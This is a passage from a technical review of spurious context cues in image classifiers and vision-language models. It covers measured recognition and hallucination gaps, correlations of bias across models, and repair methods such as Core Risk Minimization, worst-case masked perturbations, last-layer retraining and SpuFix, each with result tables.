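| Llama-3.2 | COCO | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | COCO | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | COCO | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

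Every model has both gaps on both sets of photographs. The recognition gap ranges from about 7 to 20 points and the hallucination gap from about 5 to 19. A model with a large recognition gap doesn't always have a large hallucination gap. GPT-4o-mini, for example, has the largest recognition gap on COCO but one of the smaller hallucination gaps. Qwen3.5, the newest model, has larger gaps than Qwen2-VL on ImageNet and smaller ones on COCO.

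The researchers warn against comparing models by these numbers, because they choose the cue separately for each model. Choosing the largest of many gaps also exaggerates the result, since chance differences between photographs will make some cues look stronger than they are. They compared the gaps with a random baseline and report that the signal is statistically significant, but the averages are for the worst cue found in each class, not a typical one.

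Unlabelled objects may also make the ImageNet hallucination rates too high. The photographs "without" an object are a random sample from other classes, and some of those that show a cue may also contain the object. A correct "yes" would then count as a hallucination. The researchers excluded three COCO classes because of unlabelled objects.

Changing the question did not solve the problem. When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to describe the image before answering, its hallucination rate with a cue present fell from 9.5% to 4.0%, but the share of objects it found without a cue also fell, from 91.9% to 82.3%. The model had become less likely to say yes in general. Warning the models about the strongest cue by name did not remove the gaps either.

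Part of the bias seems to come from the image encoder. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise the Hard ImageNet classes from an encoder's features, without the language model. The average recognition gap was about 6 points, close to Qwen2-VL's 5.9. But the training photographs usually showed the object and cue together, so the classifiers could have learned the association from those photographs instead of getting it from the encoder.

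### Whether models trained on the same data share the same biases

Moayeri and colleagues conclude from their 89 models that a model's training data influences its bias far more than its architecture or training method does. Their main evidence is that models have large gaps in the same classes. The correlation between two models' class gaps averaged 0.69 across all pairs. The variance of the gaps was also 3.1 times as large between classes as between models.

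Tests on altered images showed a similar pattern. When the regions of all 5,000 labelled features were greyed out, blurred or scrambled, the accuracy losses of a ResNet-50 and a small DeiT had a correlation of 0.72, despite the networks' different architectures.

Shared test photographs could explain some of this agreement. Each class gap depends on the same 20 photographs for every model. If two of the ten low-spuriosity otter photographs are blurred or mislabelled, most models will get them wrong, and those models' otter gaps will all rise even if none of the models relies on water. The small number of photographs also inflates the variation between classes. A model that is 80% accurate on both high- and low-spuriosity photographs has a true gap of zero, but with ten of each, chance would typically shift the measured gap by about 18 points. Most of this chance variation cancels out in a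 model's average gap, which covers 357 classes. Researchers could test whether shared photographs contribute to the agreement by splitting the photographs in two and comparing one model's gaps on the first half with another model's gaps on the second.

Models' gaps can also be highly correlated when one model is more biased than another. If one model has gaps of 5, 10 and 15 points in three classes and another has gaps of 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is perfect although the second model's gaps are twice as large. The correlation can show that models are weak in the same classes, but not whether the training method reduces or increases that weakness.

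Nearly all of the 89 models were trained on ImageNet, but testing the claim that training data matters more than training method requires varying both. Zero-shot CLIP is the main exception, and its gaps correlate least with those of other models, as the claim predicts. However, CLIP differs from the others in both data and method, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

Spurious ImageNet provides a better test because it includes the same architectures trained on different data. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k typically raised the average AUC by about 0.06, but ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet-1k differed by up to 0.13. Even ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which have closely related architectures, scored 0.851 and 0.748. On CounterAnimal, the loss ranged from 9 to 18 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on different datasets, and from 11 to 24 points for models of different sizes trained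 on LAION-2B.

These results support the narrower claim that the training data largely determines which cues are available in each class, so if one ImageNet model uses bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds, others probably do too. How strongly a model uses a cue also depends on how it was built and trained. In the patch-removal test by Kang and colleagues, for example, the training method alone made a large difference.

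## Using the labels to train or repair models

If training affects how much a network relies on context, engineers can try to train networks to rely on it less. The Salient ImageNet masks mark roughly which parts of a training photograph belong to the object, so a training procedure can discourage the network from using the rest. If the architecture and photographs stay the same, any change in measured reliance must come from the training procedure.

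### Core Risk Minimization

Singla and colleagues proposed such a procedure together with Salient ImageNet-1M. Core Risk Minimization makes the average error small on training photographs with random noise outside the core region:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z}\; \ell_\theta\big(x + z \odot (1-c),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $y$ its label, $c$ its core mask and $z$ random noise of strength $\sigma$. The noise makes the context less useful as evidence and leaves the object clear. If the mask is 1 everywhere, $1-c$ is zero, so no noise is added and the formula describes ordinary training. Singla and colleagues wanted this property so that the network could still learn from photographs where no core feature is known to be visible, such as the one that shows the flame but not the matchstick.

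Averaging over every possible noise pattern is impractical, so they tried two approximations:

- *Random noising* draws one noise pattern for each photograph. Networks overfitted to the noise and lost clean accuracy, so the researchers left it out of randomly selected batches, for example half of them.
- *Saliency regularization* adds no noise. It penalizes the network by the amount $\|(1-c)\odot\nabla_x \ell_\theta(x,y)\|^2$. The gradient $\nabla_x \ell_\theta$ measures how much the error would change if each pixel changed slightly, so the penalty is large when small changes outside the core region matter.

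For training, they merged all the core maps of a class, including those of features that were barely active in the photograph. This let them use over a million training photographs, but the masks were less accurate. They didn't dilate these masks. Dilation would let the network use more of the surroundings without penalty, but it would favour spurious features close to the object, such as the fingers under a band aid.

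They then trained ResNet-50s from scratch and tested them on photographs that the networks had not seen. These are averages over four runs:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37% ± 0.67 | 52.02% ± 1.95 | 12.12% ± 1.75 | 0.624 ± 0.035 |
| Random noising | 73.74% ± 0.69 | 59.23% ± 6.36 | 11.49% ± 5.67 | 0.692 ± 0.102 |
| Saliency regularization | 75.06% ± 0.11 | 54.37% ± 1.66 | 12.37% ± 2.39 | 0.633 ± 0.053 |
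| Both | 74.95% ± 0.19 | 63.86% ± 2.92 | 8.97% ± 2.95 | 0.759 ± 0.063 |

With both methods, context noise lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points instead of 22, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. Measured reliance on context can therefore change a lot without any change in architecture.

Even the ordinary network in this table has a higher RCS than the pretrained ResNet-50 (0.464), but only scores within the table can be compared fairly. The pretrained network had already been trained on the test photographs, and the new networks were trained without random cropping because the masks fit only the central crop of each photograph.

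### Ignoring the context or only the noise

The training noise and the test noise are the same kind and cover nearly the same region, so a network could learn to handle noise in the context and still rely on the water when the photograph is clean.

The network may have become more tolerant of noise in general even though its spurious accuracy fell. General tolerance alone should raise accuracy when noise covers the object. But the noise never covered the core region during training, so the network may also have learned that the clean part of a noisy photograph contains the object. When the test puts noise on the object instead, the network would then rely on the context, and its accuracy would fall.

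Saliency regularization is a better check because it involves no noise. On its own, it raised core accuracy by only 2 points and RCS by 0.009, which is less than the variation between runs. Most of the gain therefore depends on training with the kind of noise used in the test. Adding saliency regularization to random noising raised core accuracy by another 4.6 points, but the results for random noising varied so much between runs that four runs are too few to establish the size of this extra gain.

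The masks create a similar problem because the training and test masks come from the same neurons of the same robust network. If those neurons miss an animal's tail, training discourages the network from using the tail, and the test counts it as context. Testing the networks on unaltered photographs, such as photographs of otters on land, would avoid both the noise and the masks.

### Why random noise may not be enough

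*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to doubt random noising. The paper studies training in which people mark the irrelevant parts of each image, and cites Salient ImageNet as evidence that this is possible on a large scale.

In their example, a linear model predicts a number $y$. During training, $D$ irrelevant features are all exactly equal to $y$, and one relevant feature equals $y$ plus an error with variance $1/K$. After training with random noise on the irrelevant features, the model gives the relevant feature a weight of

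$$\frac{K}{K+D}$$

and divides the remaining weight among the irrelevant ones. If $K$ is 100 and there are 100 irrelevant features, the relevant feature gets half the weight. With 9,900 irrelevant features, it gets 1%. Each noisy feature is a poor guide to $y$ on its own, but the noise cancels when the model averages thousands of them. Water can cover thousands of pixels in a photograph, so a network might average out the noise there in much the same way.

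Gradient penalties have a different weakness because they restrict the model only at the training examples. Heo and colleagues trained a small network on points with two features, one of them irrelevant. Near each training point, the boundary between the classes did not depend on the irrelevant feature, but the boundary curved overall, so the feature still affected predictions. Straightening the boundary required strong smoothing, which prevents the model's output from changing quickly anywhere and can lower accuracy.

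Heo and colleagues therefore replace random noise with the most harmful change they can find. This is adversarial training, the method that produces robust models, restricted to the irrelevant region. The network minimises

$$\ell_\theta(x,y) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell_\theta(x + \epsilon \odot m,\, y)$$

where $m$ marks the irrelevant region, $\kappa$ limits the change to any one pixel, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of the second term. They tested this on about 600 photographs from six Salient ImageNet classes, starting from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet:

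| Training | Accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4% | 0.479 |
| Gradient penalty | 88.3% | 0.525 |
| Worst-case changes | 93.8% | 0.587 |
| Both | 94.6% | 0.650 |

As in the larger experiment, the combination worked best, this time lowering accuracy by 1.8 points. The gradient penalty alone lowered it by 8 points, which fits the concern about smoothing. But the test is small, the network's pretraining data included the photographs, and RCS still measures the response to noise.

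Two of their other tests don't use noise. In the first, each training image shows a handwritten digit next to a simple decoy that reveals the label, but in the test images the decoy suggests a wrong label. Ordinary training reached 15.1% accuracy, training with random noise 29.5%, and training with worst-case changes 67.6%. Adding the gradient penalty to the worst-case changes raised accuracy to 96.9%. Random noise therefore removed little of the reliance on the decoy, but this is an extreme case because every pixel in the irrelevant half of the image indicates the label.

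The second test uses unaltered photographs of skin lesions. About half of the harmless lesions in the dataset have a coloured patch beside them, and an ordinary network learns to use it. The combined method raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, so masks can reduce reliance on a real spurious feature. However, it missed more cancers, with accuracy on cancerous lesions falling from 79.6% to 70.4%. Salient ImageNet's coarse masks may also work less well than masks drawn around a patch.

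### Retraining the last layer

A repair that needs less compute changes only the weights that turn the network's features into class scores. For example, it can lower the weight of the mountain feature in the ibex score.

Moayeri and colleagues used their spuriosity ranking to choose photographs for repairing models. For each of the 357 classes with a labelled spurious feature, they took the 100 training photographs with the lowest spuriosity and continued training the existing last layer on them. These 35,700 photographs make up less than 3% of the training set. They leave out photographs with strong spurious cues, so the sample isn't balanced. Each photograph has to pass through the full network only once, so the repair takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

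In five networks, including ResNets and vision transformers, extra training on selected photographs reduced the spurious gap by 10 to 20 points and validation accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Training on 100 random photographs per class did not reduce the bias, so the improvement came from the choice of photographs and not from the extra training.

The researchers stopped training as soon as the gap dropped below 5 points, so the small final gap is less impressive than it looks. Part of the reduction also came from lower accuracy on high-spuriosity photographs, where the networks tuned on random photographs did far better. The repair makes accuracy more even, which helps if the usual context will often be missing, but it lowers accuracy when that context is present.

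In an earlier version of the paper, Moayeri and colleagues trained new last layers from scratch for a ResNet-50 and a small DeiT. They also tested the resulting models on ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which contain unusual photographs, artworks and drawings and don't depend on the spuriosity ranking. Training on low-spuriosity photographs gave the highest effective robustness. But effective robustness also rises when a model's ordinary ImageNet score falls and its accuracy on the new images stays the same, and the researchers claim only that accuracy on the new images did not drop.

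It is also less well known whether such repairs help when objects are small or off-centre, according to *Corner Cases*. In its tests, retraining the last layer on equal groups gave one network a small gain on the hardest images and the other none.

### Subtracting spurious components

Neuhaus and colleagues developed SpuFix, which requires no retraining. Their neural PCA splits the score of class $c$ into an average and a contribution $\alpha_l(x)$ from each component. SpuFix subtracts the positive contributions of the components that people labelled as spurious:

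$$s_c^{\text{fixed}}(x) = s_c(x) - \sum_{l \in S_c} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

where $S_c$ is the set of spurious components for the class. The labels are their own 322, not those of Salient ImageNet.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a bee on a bird feeder scores 9 for hummingbird and 7 for bee, and that the feeder component contributes 4 to the hummingbird score. SpuFix removes that contribution, which lowers the hummingbird score to 5 and changes the prediction to bee. The same neurons can still contribute to the scores of other classes.

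The components come from one robust ResNet-50, so applying SpuFix to another classifier requires finding the matching directions in that classifier's features. Let $\psi(x)$ be the list of contributions that the classifier's own neurons make to the class score, and $\bar\psi$ its average over the class. The matching direction is proportional to

$$\sum_{x} \big(\psi(x)-\bar\psi\big)\,\alpha_l(x)$$

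where the sum covers the training photographs of the class. Neurons that contribute more when the feeder component is high get positive values in this direction, and neurons that contribute less get negative ones. This step needs no new labels.

Neuhaus and colleagues measured the effect with Spurious ImageNet, where an AUC of 1 is perfect:

| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
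|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 (source of the components) | None | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| Robust ResNet-50 (Salient ImageNet's) | None | 57.9% | 57.2% | 0.651 | 0.764 |
| ConvNeXt-L | None | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | None | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
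| CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | LAION-2B | 88.2% | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

SpuFix improved every network in the table, with almost no loss of accuracy for the standard ones. Neuhaus and colleagues recommend it for any ImageNet model, but the gains are small outside the two robust networks. For ConvNeXt-L, SpuFix raised the AUC by 0.016, while pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised it by 0.107. The matching directions may capture only part of what a different network uses to detect a cue.

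The test also favours the repair. Spurious ImageNet includes the feeder images because they strongly activate the feeder component, so subtracting that component is bound to lower their hummingbird scores. The first robust network still scored only 0.763 afterwards, which is more surprising. The feeder must also affect the hummingbird score through components that nobody labelled as spurious.

SpuFix also corrects only one kind of error, because it removes a spurious feature's positive contribution to the class score but keeps any negative one. The contribution is negative when the feature is weaker than average for the class. If most photographs of drakes show water, a drake on dry land still gets a lower score because the water is missing. Retraining the last layer on low-spuriosity photographs targets this error.
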